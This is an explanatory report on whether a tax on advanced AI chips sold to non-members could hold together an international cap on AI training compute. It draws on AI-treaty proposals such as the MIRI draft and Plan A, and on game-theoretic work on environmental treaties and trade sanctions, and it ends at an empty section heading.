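# Could a tax on advanced chips hold together an international limit on AI training compute?

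## What would a levy on chips be meant to hold together?

An international compute limit is an agreement among states to cap the computing power that anyone in their territory may use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models. Several groups proposed such agreements in 2025 and 2026, mostly out of fear that companies or governments will soon build systems that nobody can control. No higher authority can force a country to join or stay. A levy on chips is one possible substitute. Members would tax sales of the specialised processors needed for AI training to countries outside the agreement, so that staying out would cost money. The idea comes from environmental economics, where researchers have studied for thirty years why countries stay out of treaties that would benefit them all, and whether a trade penalty can bring them in.

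### Training compute, and why a limit would fall on it

Developers train a model by repeatedly adjusting billions of internal numbers until its outputs improve. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each roughly one addition or multiplication. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, at 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second under the fairly optimistic conditions they assume. At that rate, sixteen H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need six years to train DeepSeek-V3, and a thousand would need about five weeks.

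A compute limit is an agreed ceiling on training compute, or on the computing capacity a party may use to train frontier models (the most capable models at any given time). Most proposals would not restrict the use of existing models.

Scher and colleagues use compute as a proxy for how dangerous the finished model will be. They write that they would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it. A fixed compute limit would also weaken over time. By the estimate they cite, better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year, so after two years the limit would allow models that would have needed nine times as much compute at the start. This is why their agreement restricts research on algorithms as well as training.

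Still, compute has practical advantages that talent and ideas lack. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the organisation's scientific advisers, gives as its first argument for compute that frontier AI cannot do without it. Compute is also physical. A data centre with 100,000 H100s has a large footprint and draws a great deal of electricity, and Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites a tenth of that size. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 chips and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) compares two ways of confirming where chips are. Inspectors could begin visiting data centres immediately if states let them in, or mechanisms in the chips could report their location remotely. Scher and colleagues expect on-chip controls that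 could withstand a competent state to take another two to five years to develop.

For a levy, the most important advantage of chips is that suppliers can withhold them. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, has around 90 percent of the market for the advanced processors inside them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits, and two or three firms dominate the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips also need. Each of these is a chokepoint input, meaning that a product cannot do without it and very few suppliers make it. Ordinary electronics are a poor replacement for AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, an essay on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that has backed chip regulation, points out that delays and memory problems make a pile of small chips far less useful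 than their total arithmetic capacity would suggest.

The United States already uses this position to restrict sales of its best chips to China. The AI company Anthropic describes the controls as "incredibly successful", though it also says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by exploiting loopholes and extracting knowledge from American models. Anthropic competes with those laboratories, so its assessment deserves some caution. China also has its own chip industry, with Huawei designing AI chips and SMIC manufacturing them, so the chokepoint constrains some buyers more than others.

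### Two proposals

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, a draft that the campaigner Andrea Miotti worked on, made a worldwide ceiling on compute its main provision. Two later proposals are more detailed and differ a good deal in what they would allow.

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence (AI far better than people at every cognitive task) as likely to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Their November 2025 draft treaty would have the United States and China lead a coalition open to every state. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. On-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and smaller runs would need no permission. Sixteen H100s can do roughly 10²² FLOP in a week. Any cluster with more computing capacity than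 sixteen H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored facility, and each party would have 120 days to find and register its clusters.

This is a severe limit, and the halt could last decades. Between 50 and 100 models, including DeepSeek-V3, had already passed the proposed ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. The draft would let people keep running those models but would ban any further training of them beyond 10²³ FLOP.

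How many countries join matters as much as the ceiling. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but other countries did not, another developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Scher and colleagues expect the two powers to draw in nearly all other states, partly by offering security guarantees and access to supervised AI infrastructure, and by imposing economic sanctions if those offers fail. If a state builds dangerous AI regardless, the draft allows sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware as a last resort.

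Plan A is looser about compute and more ambitious about what to do with the time. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, presents it in a long scenario, which *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), the two governments reach a deal in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches the best human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each side declares its compute, inspectors count chips, and training happens only in audited clusters.

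Reaching that position depends on controlling the chip supply. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Washington and Beijing would order the few chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and would send auditors to check. In the opinion of the blog's author, who contributed to Plan A, this part is "easy". The planners estimate that the two governments could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips.

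Plan A puts a price on compute, but members pay it. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review of the scenario, quotes a passage in which participating countries cap their production of robots and computing hardware at fourfold growth a year and issue permits under the cap. The American allowance for 2032 is five billion H100-equivalents. Companies pay for permits because they are scarce, while a country that rejects the deal pays nothing under this scheme.

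Under Plan A, a country that breaches the agreement loses the hardware itself. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, a critique by a research organisation, describes an arrangement in which the United States places nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and its chips work only while China keeps sending them encrypted messages. China would accept a matching risk. The summary of *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, puts the authors' own odds of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20 percent.

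### The politics in December 2026

No international compute limit is in force, but pressure to slow down has grown inside the industry. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the call.

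President Trump rejected the call for a slowdown within days. He told journalists at his golf resort in Ireland that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He considered the warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for them (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also dismissed domestic guardrails, saying that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

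Trump's position softened somewhat in November, when he discussed AI with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) that Trump said afterwards they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. The Chinese account, she reports, called for AI to stay "always under human control". Neither phrase commits anyone to a ceiling on training. The Scher proposal still conceded in its abstract, when it appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, that the political will for such an agreement did not exist. The compute limit that a levy might hold together is therefore an agreement nobody has yet signed, and it would need the support of the United States, whose companies design most of the chips.

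### The levy, and three ways to defect

A levy here is a tax on a traded input: advanced chips, the equipment that makes them, or rented computing time in a data centre. Suppose the members of an agreement to limit compute charged non-members a 50 percent levy, a rate chosen only for illustration, on a chip that sells for $40,000. A non-member that wanted 10,000 chips would pay $600 million instead of $400 million, and it could avoid the extra $200 million by joining the agreement and complying with it.

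The proposal joins two largely separate bodies of work. Economists who study environmental treaties have worked out when trade penalties make joining a treaty the better choice for a country, usually in the context of carbon emissions. Writers on AI treaties have concentrated on verification, meaning how one government could check that another was keeping to the limit. Gan comes close to connecting the two. The economist Scott Barrett argued in 2003 that environmental treaties work when their terms make countries want to join and comply without outside compulsion, and Gan asks whether a pause in AI development could meet the same test. But Gan's model has no tax and relies instead on monitoring and on each side's readiness to resume development if it catches the other cheating.

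Most AI proposals that do use the chip trade against outsiders would have members refuse to sell to them. The Scher draft sets a "presumption of denial" for chip sales to countries that have not joined. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state without certified regulation of frontier AI could not import advanced chips. A levy would instead allow sales at a higher price.

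How much that higher price could achieve depends on how a country defects. It could refuse to join, withdraw openly, or remain a member and secretly breach the limit, and a levy would affect each kind of defection at a different stage.

The levy is best suited to a country that refuses to join. Everyone knows the country is outside the agreement, so nobody has to prove wrongdoing, and the levy applies from its first order. Members would still have to stop their own companies from reselling untaxed chips to that country. The levy also covers only chips bought from members, so a country that could make adequate chips at home would avoid much of it.

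Open withdrawal is a harder problem, because the departing state keeps the chips it bought at the members' price. A levy would make it more expensive to replace or add to those chips, but would not affect the ones already installed. AI chips typically last only a few years, so the pressure would build, though perhaps too slowly if the state needed only months to gain a decisive lead. Scher and colleagues worry about a country that joins, builds up a chip industry and then leaves. Their draft therefore requires the United States and China to jointly approve sales of chipmaking equipment, even between members, and allows limits on how many chips the world makes each year. Plan A's planners have the same worry about chips that accumulate during the deal. Kokotajlo thinks that if the deal collapsed, the race could resume with ten or even a hundred times as much compute as before, which is why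 the plan exposes new data centres to destruction by the other side.

A levy does nothing at first against a secret breach. The state is still a member, so it still buys chips at the members' price, and it pays no tax on any it smuggles. The other members can't charge it for the breach until someone discovers it. To detect breaches, the Scher draft relies on intelligence services, protected whistleblowers and up to 20 inspections a year in any one country, at 24 hours' notice. Plan A's planners expect searchers to miss 1.5 percent of chips, and they assume that China might hide these. By Astral Codex Ten's account, they calculate that a secret project using those chips would need more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. If that figure is right, the other members would have years to find the project and respond. The figure depends heavily on how much compute such a project would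 need, and the review of Plan A calls the planners' guesses about this plausible but uncertain.

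## Why do treaties that supply a public good lose their members?

Environmental treaties have trouble keeping members because a country outside the treaty still gets most of the benefits. A stable climate is a public good, meaning that it benefits everyone whether or not they paid for it. If other countries cut their emissions, a country that does nothing gets the same climate and keeps its money, which economists call free-riding.

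A government can prevent free-riding within its borders by taxing everyone. No one can tax governments in the same way, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that each party prefers to stay in. In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, Barrett thinks negotiators often overlook this. The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, concentrated on targets and timetables and gave too little thought to why countries would join or comply.

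### What countries do without a treaty

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, estimates how little countries would do to limit carbon emissions if each acted alone. Suppose each country sets whatever carbon price suits it best, through a tax for example. The efficient price for a tonne of carbon dioxide equals the damage that tonne does to the whole world, but a country acting alone counts only the damage it suffers itself. In Nordhaus's simplest model, damage is proportional to economic output, so a country with a fifth of world output charges a fifth of the efficient price, and smaller countries charge less.

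Nordhaus calculates a world average by weighting each country's price by its share of output. A country with a fifth of output charges a fifth of the efficient price, so it adds 4 percent of the efficient price to the average. Ten equal countries would average 10 percent of the efficient price. With the actual sizes of the world's economies, the average is about 12 percent. This assumes that all countries have the same emissions and damage per dollar of output, but a fuller model with twelve regions gave a similar result, 11 percent.

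A treaty should improve on this, because members can take account of the damage they do to each other. But each country also has to decide whether to be a member.

### Two tests borrowed from cartels

Economists analyse whether countries will join or leave a treaty with a method taken from the study of cartels. Firms in a cartel agree to sell less so that the price rises. A firm outside the cartel also gets the higher price, but can sell as much as it likes. In 1983 Claude d'Aspremont and colleagues proposed two conditions for a cartel to last. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) restates them for treaties. A treaty is internally stable if no member gains by leaving, and externally stable if no outsider gains by joining. Both conditions assume that members choose what is best for them as a group, while each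 outsider chooses what is best for itself.

Carraro and Siniscalco applied the conditions to environmental treaties in 1993, as did Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* in 1994. They found that only two or three countries would usually join without an additional incentive. Barrett concluded that such treaties can do little when many countries share the resource.

### A treaty that stops at three

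Barrett and Dannenberg (2019) use simple payoffs in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*. Each country either contributes to the public good or keeps a payoff of 5. Each contribution gives every country 2, including the contributor. A country that contributes therefore gives up 5 to get 2 back, and no country will do that alone. But if ten countries all contributed, each would get 20, compared with 5 if none did.

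If some of the ten sign a treaty, they decide together whether to contribute. Two members would each get 4 by contributing and 5 by not contributing, so they don't contribute. Three members would each get 6 by contributing, so they do. The table shows what happens as membership grows.

| Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets | A member that left would get |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
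| 3 | 6 | 11 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 13 | 11 |
| 5 | 10 | 15 | 13 |
| 10 | 20 | – | 23 |

With three members, each outsider has 11, which is the 5 it kept plus 6 from the three contributions. The treaty is internally stable because if a member left, the remaining two would stop contributing and the leaver would fall from 6 to 5. It is also externally stable, since an outsider that joined as the fourth member would fall from 11 to 8.

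Suppose four countries had signed anyway. Each gets 8. If one leaves, the other three still gain by contributing, so they carry on. The leaver recovers its 5 and loses only the 2 it got from its own contribution, so it ends up with 11, which is 3 more than before. The same holds for any larger treaty. A treaty of three holds together because it would collapse if any member left.

In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1997) shows that with payoffs of this kind, the stable membership is the smallest whole number above the ratio of the cost of contributing to the benefit of one contribution. Here that ratio is 5 divided by 2, or 2.5, so the stable membership is three. This number doesn't depend on how many countries there are, so three contributors achieve 30 percent of the possible gain from cooperation among ten countries, but only 3 percent among a hundred.

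The theory doesn't determine which three countries join. Every country would rather stay out and get 11 than join and get 6. Barrett notes that if countries decided one after another, the early ones would all refuse and the last three would have to join.

A clause dissolving the treaty if any of the ten countries leaves would not solve this, because the remaining members would not follow it. If they did, a leaver would get 5 instead of 20, so nobody would leave. But once a country had left, the other nine would get 18 each by keeping the treaty and only 5 each by dissolving it. They would keep it, and the leaver would get 23.

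### Small or shallow

In practice countries choose how much to cut, and each further cut costs more than the last. The limit of three members can still hold under these conditions. An example by Barrett, published by the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, has ten identical countries. A country acting alone cuts its pollution by 40 units. Treaty members cut by 80 units each if there are two of them, 120 if there are three and 160 if there are four, because each takes into account the benefit to every member.

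A country that leaves the four-member treaty goes back to cutting its pollution by 40 units instead of 160, which saves it 3,000. The other three members reduce their cuts from 160 to 120 each. The total cut falls from 880 to 640, and the extra pollution does 2,400 in damage to the country that left, so it gains 600 overall. In a treaty of three, a member would neither gain nor lose by leaving, so three is the most members a treaty can keep. A treaty of three raises the world's combined benefit from 38,000 to 57,200, while full cooperation would raise it to 200,000.

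*On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) explains why changing the cost and benefit figures makes no difference in this kind of model. A member's saving from leaving rises with the square of the number of other members, while its loss from the weaker cuts they then make rises only in proportion to that number. In a treaty with more than three members, the saving is always larger than the loss, so a member does better by leaving.

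Nordhaus gets much the same result for carbon prices. Two countries can both gain by raising their prices to cover the damage they do to each other, and he suggests that the 2014 climate agreement between the United States and China might be an example. But ten identical countries would settle into five pairs, which would only double the average price, to a fifth of the efficient level.

The limit of three members depends on assumptions about costs and benefits. The FAO text lists other assumptions under which stable membership ranges from none to every country. In Barrett's 1997 model, large treaties survive when there is little to gain from them. For example, if contributing costs a country 149 and each contribution gives every country 1, all 150 countries can sustain a treaty, but each is better off by only 1 than if nobody had contributed.

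Countries can also attract members to a treaty by asking less of them. In Harstad's version, members may give each other's interests only partial weight when they set their cuts. The treaty can have at most three members if they give those interests full weight, but eleven if they give them a weight of one-fifth. Each of the eleven makes the same extra effort as each of the three, so the larger treaty achieves more in total, though far less than eleven fully cooperating countries could. Harstad thinks this fits the history of climate treaties. Only 37 countries took on binding cuts under Kyoto, while the Paris Agreement of 2015, which lets each country choose its own pledge, has 195 signatories.

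Laboratory experiments give some support to both claims. In *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm had volunteers play games of this type and confirmed the pessimistic prediction about coalitions. However, groups that had to negotiate over a lowest common denominator often came close to the best possible outcome. The experimenters required every player in those groups to negotiate, but nobody can force a sovereign state to do so.

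### Why threats to punish do not rescue large treaties

We have assumed so far that each country chooses only once. Real governments deal with each other for decades, so they could punish a free-rider later. Game theory results known as folk theorems show that if players care enough about the future, threats of later punishment can sustain cooperation among any number of them.

Under the best-known threat, called Grim, everybody stops contributing for good if anyone ever fails to contribute. In the ten-country example, a cheat would gain 3 in the first round and then get 5 instead of 20 in every round after that. The threat would deter anyone who believed it, but carrying it out would also leave the other nine with 5 instead of 20. All ten could do better by agreeing to start again. Barrett argues that because diplomats can always reopen talks, a threat is credible only if the countries that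 have to carry it out would still want to when the time came. Economists call such a threat renegotiation-proof.

A milder strategy, Getting-Even, sometimes passes this test, but it fails with four countries. A country that skips a contribution must make amends by contributing for one round while the others contribute nothing. The cheat gets 11 in the round when it cheats and 2 in the round when it makes amends, for a total of 13. Cooperating in both rounds would give it 16, so the punishment is severe enough to deter cheating. But during the round of amends the other three get 7 each (the 5 they keep plus 2 from the cheat's contribution), and they would get 8 if they forgave the cheat and everyone contributed. The threat is empty because they would do better to forgive.

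With three countries, punishing still brings 7 and forgiving only 6, so the threat is credible. With ten countries, forgiving would bring 20 and punishing only 7, so the threat is not credible. The limit is again three countries. Barrett also checked whether having only some of the countries punish would help, and found no such arrangement that could sustain full cooperation in a larger group.

Members of such a treaty can punish only by supplying less of a good they want themselves. Nordhaus calls this an internal penalty, as opposed to an external one such as a tariff, which comes from outside the problem and changes how much a country gains from each choice.

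Barrett argues that a punishment strong enough to stop countries from leaving will also stop members from cheating, because the worst a cheat can do is what it would have done as an outsider. He therefore regards free-riding by outsiders, rather than cheating by members, as the real constraint. Harstad disagrees, because a country that openly stays out loses the benefit of the others' extra effort at once, whereas a secret cheat keeps it until someone notices. Much of the disagreement is about timing. Barrett assumes that countries care almost as much about the next round as about this one, so a short delay before punishment hardly matters. If detection is slow or unreliable, Harstad's view is more convincing. In his model, a lower chance of catching cheats means that members may have to settle for smaller cuts.

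Harstad also finds that a larger treaty can make compliance easier, because a member that cheats has more cooperation to lose. But that result depends on the threat that all members will abandon their cuts after a single breach, and Barrett does not consider that kind of threat credible.

### More hopeful models

Several economists have found ways for larger treaties to survive. In a model by Harstad and Marco Battaglini, members choose how long their treaty lasts. Countries bargain over emissions, but each decides for itself how much to invest in clean energy. A country that has invested can cut emissions cheaply, so the others press it to accept a tighter limit in the next negotiation. Countries expect this, so they invest too little when new talks are near.

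That weakness discourages free-riding. If all the expected members join, they sign a long treaty and invest heavily. If one country stays out, the others may sign a short treaty so that they can bring that country in next time. With new talks approaching, they invest less, so emissions rise and the absent country suffers along with everyone else, which makes staying out less attractive.

The effect can be large, but it depends on the relative cost of clean energy. Suppose countries value the next period at 90 percent of the present one. If expanding clean energy costs as much as cutting energy use, Harstad's formulas allow up to 21 members. If it costs 50 percent more, they allow six. The effect also depends on the order of events. Harstad reports that Eichner and Kollenbach found the stable group was small again when they changed the timing so that short treaties no longer discouraged investment.

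Other models make countries more farsighted. The standard tests assume that a country considering departure expects the remaining members to stay. Suppose instead that it expects others to follow it out and that nobody can rejoin. In the FAO example, a treaty of four shrinks to three, so a member of a five-country treaty knows that if it leaves, a second country will leave too. It would get 6,200 as an outsider to a treaty of three but gets 7,000 by staying, so the treaty of five is stable. By the same reasoning, eight is stable, and in larger worlds so are 13 and 20. Eight members out of ten would bring the world 161,200 of the possible 200,000. This is a big improvement, but it requires every government to predict correctly how a chain of departures would end.

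Countries could also use payments to share the gains differently. Barrett argued in his article on the international commons that payments between countries do almost nothing by themselves, because someone still has to enforce them. But Harstad cites a 2001 paper in which Barrett later found that payments can be necessary for a large treaty when countries differ greatly. *Two Margins of Climate Cooperation* (Cai, Cui and colleagues, 2025) also finds that dividing the gains according to what each member adds supports larger groups than making no payments.

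Their main result, however, is that the stable group of cooperating countries shrinks as the danger grows. They model twelve regions as the planet warms towards a tipping point, a threshold beyond which damage could jump abruptly. In their simulations, India leaves in about 2046, when warming reaches 2°C and tipping becomes possible, and a group of other Asian countries leaves after the tipping event. The rich regions remain. The threat makes countries more cautious about their own emissions, but it also makes the members' cuts more valuable to those outside, and in the simulations this temptation to free-ride is the stronger effect. The exact dates depend heavily on the assumed damages and on the model's rule for choosing among several possible stable groups.

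Grabisch and colleagues add a cost of leaving, which could be money or a damaged reputation. Their example has three countries that suffer from pollution and a fourth that does not. Without an exit cost, the process always ends with a treaty of two. With an exit cost of at least 1.424, a treaty of all four can hold. That is a high cost, since the fourth country earns only 4.5 on its own. Even then, the full treaty forms only if the fourth country signs first, which has a 19 percent probability in their model. Otherwise two countries sign and the rest stay out, because a country that has never joined does not face the exit cost.

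## How does a trade penalty change the decision to stay or leave?

Unlike an exit cost, a trade penalty can also fall on countries that never joined a treaty. Under this arrangement, which economists call trade linkage, members make the terms of trade with a country depend on whether it joins the treaty and keeps to it. In the earlier ten-country example, a country that left a treaty of all ten would get 23 instead of 20. If the other nine restricted trade with it and it lost more than 3 as a result, it would do better to stay.

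Barrett developed the idea in a second 1997 paper, *The Strategy of Trade Sanctions in International Environmental Agreements*. In its model, as described by Eichner and Pethig (2014) in *Forging a global environmental agreement through trade sanctions on free riders?*, identical countries choose whether to cut pollution, and firms with some power over prices sell the same product in each country's separate market. The main result, as Hagen and Schneider (2017) summarise it in *Boon or Bane?*, is that a ban on trade with outsiders can help keep every country in the treaty if it comes with a minimum participation clause. Such a clause means the treaty binds no one until a set number of countries has joined. If the threat works, no outsiders remain, so members never have to restrict trade.

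The clause matters because the effect of a trade ban depends on how many countries impose it. A country that stopped trading with all others would mostly hurt itself, but if nearly every country belonged to the treaty, a ban would mostly hurt those outside. The clause protects early signatories until enough countries have joined. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on the ozone layer, combined a trade ban with a clause of this kind.

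A minimum participation clause only determines when the treaty starts, unlike a clause that dissolves the treaty whenever a member leaves. Once the treaty has started, the trade penalty gives members a reason to stay.

### Why trade agreements hold

Governments are also tempted to break trade agreements, yet these last much better than environmental ones. In Barrett and Dannenberg's model of trade, a country does best when it charges a tariff on a partner's goods and the partner charges none. Free trade is second best, tariffs on both sides come third, and facing the partner's tariff without charging one is worst. Each government therefore prefers to charge a tariff whatever the other does, although both prefer free trade to tariffs on both sides. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which the choice that is best for each country separately leaves both worse off.

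A tariff can benefit a country that imports enough of a good to affect its price. When that country taxes the good, its consumers buy less, and foreign sellers have to accept a lower price. Economists call this a terms-of-trade gain. Hagen and Schneider explain that the gain rises in proportion to the tariff rate, while the waste from lost trade rises with the square of the rate. Therefore only a low tariff can leave the importer better off, and the world as a whole loses whether the tariff is low or high.

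Two governments can escape the dilemma because each can retaliate directly against the other. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) gives the example of the tariffs that the United States put on imported steel in 2002. The United States kept them even after the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union then prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including citrus fruit from Florida, a battleground state in presidential elections. President George W. Bush lifted the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to start.

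Linkage would let countries use the same kind of threat against free-riders in an environmental treaty.

### If outsiders cannot retaliate

In Barrett and Dannenberg's linked treaty, members contribute to the public good, trade freely with one another and tax imports from outsiders, who contribute nothing. Barrett and Dannenberg begin by assuming, as Nordhaus does, that all countries have agreed in advance not to retaliate against such tariffs.

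A country deciding whether to join then has to compare its gain from free-riding with what it would gain by taxing imports from everyone else if it were the only member, and with what it would lose from everyone else taxing its exports if it were the only outsider. The table shows this comparison for five countries with a free-riding gain of 3, using invented tariff figures.

| Gain from taxing one outsider | Loss from one member's tariff | Only member gains | Only outsider loses | Type of game | Who joins |
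|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | Prisoners' dilemma | Nobody |
| 1 | 0.6 | 4 | 2.4 | Chicken | Three countries |
| 0.6 | 1 | 2.4 | 4 | Coordination | Everybody or nobody |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | Cooperation | Everybody |

In the prisoners' dilemma, both tariff amounts are smaller than 3, so a country does better outside the agreement, whatever the others do. In the cooperation game, both are larger than 3, so joining is always better.

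In the game of chicken, the first country to join gains 4 from tariffs and gives up only 3. But each new member leaves fewer outsiders to tax, and a fourth member would lose by joining. This case is probably rare. Tariffs lower the world's total income, so a tariff should cost its target more than it brings the country that charges it, which rules out chicken when the countries are identical.

In the coordination game, a country that is the only member would do better outside, and a country that is the only outsider would do better by joining. With these figures, a country gains by joining once two others have joined. Either every country joins or none does, depending on whether they all expect the treaty to succeed or fail.

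Barrett and Dannenberg criticise Nordhaus for hiding this difficulty. Nordhaus's simulations use an algorithm to find which regions join the club. When every region ends up in the club, the results don't show whether joining was always the best choice or was best only because the others had joined. In the second case, governments face a coordination game, and real governments might not reach the good outcome in which they all join.

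### If outsiders can retaliate

In *Coercive Trade Agreements for Climate Change*, a set of slides on the same model, Barrett calls a commitment not to retaliate "implausible". Countries normally refrain from tariffs because they expect other countries to do the same, so a country that faced a new tariff would have good reason to retaliate.

Suppose, then, that every member has a trade war with every outsider. There are N countries, free-riding brings a gain of F, and free trade with one partner is worth G more than a trade war with it. If k other countries have joined, a country that stays out has k trade wars. If it joins, it has a trade war with each of the remaining N − 1 − k outsiders instead. Joining pays if the saving from having fewer trade wars is larger than F. The two are equal when

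k = (N − 1)/2 + F/(2G).

This is the tipping point. If more than this number of countries have joined, every remaining country does better by joining too.

A country that joined alone would be in a trade war with every other country and would also lose its gain from free-riding, so no country wants to join first. This rules out two of the four possible games, chicken and cooperation. If free trade with every other country, worth G × (N − 1), is worth less than free-riding, the game is a prisoners' dilemma and linkage cannot help. If it is worth more, the game is a coordination game, and linkage can help if enough countries join.

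Barrett and Dannenberg work this out for five countries, using two values for free trade with one partner. As in the earlier example, a contribution costs 5 and gives every country 2, so a country gains 3 by free-riding. If that trade is worth 3, the tipping point is 4/2 + 3/6, or 2.5. If it is worth 1, the tipping point is 4/2 + 3/2, or 3.5. The table shows what a country gets in each case.

| Other members | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
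|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joins (trade worth 3) | 2 | 7 | 12 | 17 | 22 |
| Stays out (trade worth 3) | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 |
| Joins (trade worth 1) | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Stays out (trade worth 1) | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |

When trade is worth 3 per partner, five countries joining and none joining are both stable outcomes. Five members get 22 each, and a country that left would fall to 13. If nobody has joined, each country gets 17, and the first to join would fall to 2.

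The table also shows why countries need to commit themselves. Suppose three of the five have joined. Each outsider would get 17 by joining, instead of 14 by staying out. But each member has only two fellow members, so it would get 15 by leaving, instead of 12 by staying. The three can bring in the others only if they stay in the treaty long enough for the others to join.

A minimum participation clause set at three countries solves this problem in theory. A country can sign without risk because the treaty binds it only if at least two others sign. Once three have signed, international law obliges them to carry out the treaty, and the remaining two countries then prefer to join. Barrett and Dannenberg consider this legal obligation a weaker assumption than Nordhaus's ban on retaliation, since it binds only countries that have chosen to sign.

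If free-riding is worth a quarter as much as free trade with everyone, as in the case with 3 per partner, joining is the better choice only if more than 62.5 percent of the other countries join. If free-riding is worth three-quarters as much, the tipping point rises to 87.5 percent. Even if free-riding were worth almost nothing compared with trade, more than half of the others would have to join. A country that thinks each of the others is as likely to stay out as to join will therefore find staying out the safer choice.

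Hagen and Schneider reach a similar conclusion with a model in which countries choose how much to cut emissions. They also show that linking a treaty to tariffs can destroy one that would otherwise survive. Without tariffs, their model supports a treaty of three countries. In a world of ten countries, tariffs and retaliation would put each member in trade wars with the seven outsiders. If a member left, it would have trade wars with only the two remaining members, so tariffs give it a reason to leave. In general, tariffs and retaliation weaken a treaty with fewer than (N + 1)/2 members, where N is the number of countries in the world, and strengthen a larger one. Hagen and Schneider's *Small climate clubs should not use trade sanctions* (2022) concludes that the threat of sanctions can help keep members in a global club but can backfire for a small one.

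### Can people reach the tipping point?

Barrett and Dannenberg tested the coordination game on students at two German universities. The main part of the experiment had four versions, each with 20 groups of five. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods. Players handed in a red card to contribute or a black card not to, and earned money according to payoff tables.

Every group began with five rounds in which trade and contributions were separate, so players got the full value of free trade whatever they contributed. The group then voted on whether to switch to the linked game and played five rounds of the game that won. It repeated the vote and the five rounds three more times.

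In the unilateral versions, a single vote for linkage imposed it on the whole group, and everyone remained free to contribute or not. In the multilateral versions, linkage needed three votes out of five when trade was worth 3 per partner, and four when it was worth 1. If it passed, those who had voted for it had to contribute in all five rounds. This rule imitates a treaty with a minimum participation clause.

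| Trade gain per partner | Votes needed | Groups that linked at the first vote | Groups that ever linked | Groups that coordinated well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | One | 16 of 20 | 19 | 15 |
| 3 | Three | 10 of 20 | 19 | Almost all 19 |
| 1 | One | 20 of 20 | 20 | Fewer than 10 |
| 1 | Four | 8 of 20 | 15 | 15 |

Groups tried linkage sooner under the unilateral rule, which let one player impose it, but they failed more often, especially when trade was worth less and the tipping point was higher. After 15 of the 18 failures under this rule, the group either kept failing or went back to the unlinked game. Under the multilateral rule, groups that rejected linkage at first often adopted it later.

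The multilateral rule produced higher average earnings when trade was worth 1. When trade was worth 3, average earnings did not differ significantly, because the groups that needed a majority lost time before they linked. The lowest-earning quarter of groups did better under the multilateral rule at both trade values.

Some players hesitated to vote for linkage under the multilateral rule even though, in theory, it could not leave them worse off. Barrett and Dannenberg suggest that they did not expect linkage to change others' behaviour. In a questionnaire after the games, players who had never played the linked game expected much the same behaviour with or without linkage, while those who had played it expected a difference. Playing the games may have shaped these answers.

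In a further test, a majority had to approve linkage, but its supporters could still refuse to contribute. Groups did no better than under the unilateral rule. In the published version of the study, *The Decision to Link Trade Agreements to the Supply of Global Public Goods* (2022), Barrett and Dannenberg conclude that linkage needs both a majority and a commitment by that majority.

The experiment probably understates how harmful failure would be between governments. A group that gave up on linkage got free trade back at once, while a real trade war could continue long after the treaty that caused it had collapsed. The players were also identical, but real countries differ greatly in how much a trade war would hurt them.

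### A club with unequal members

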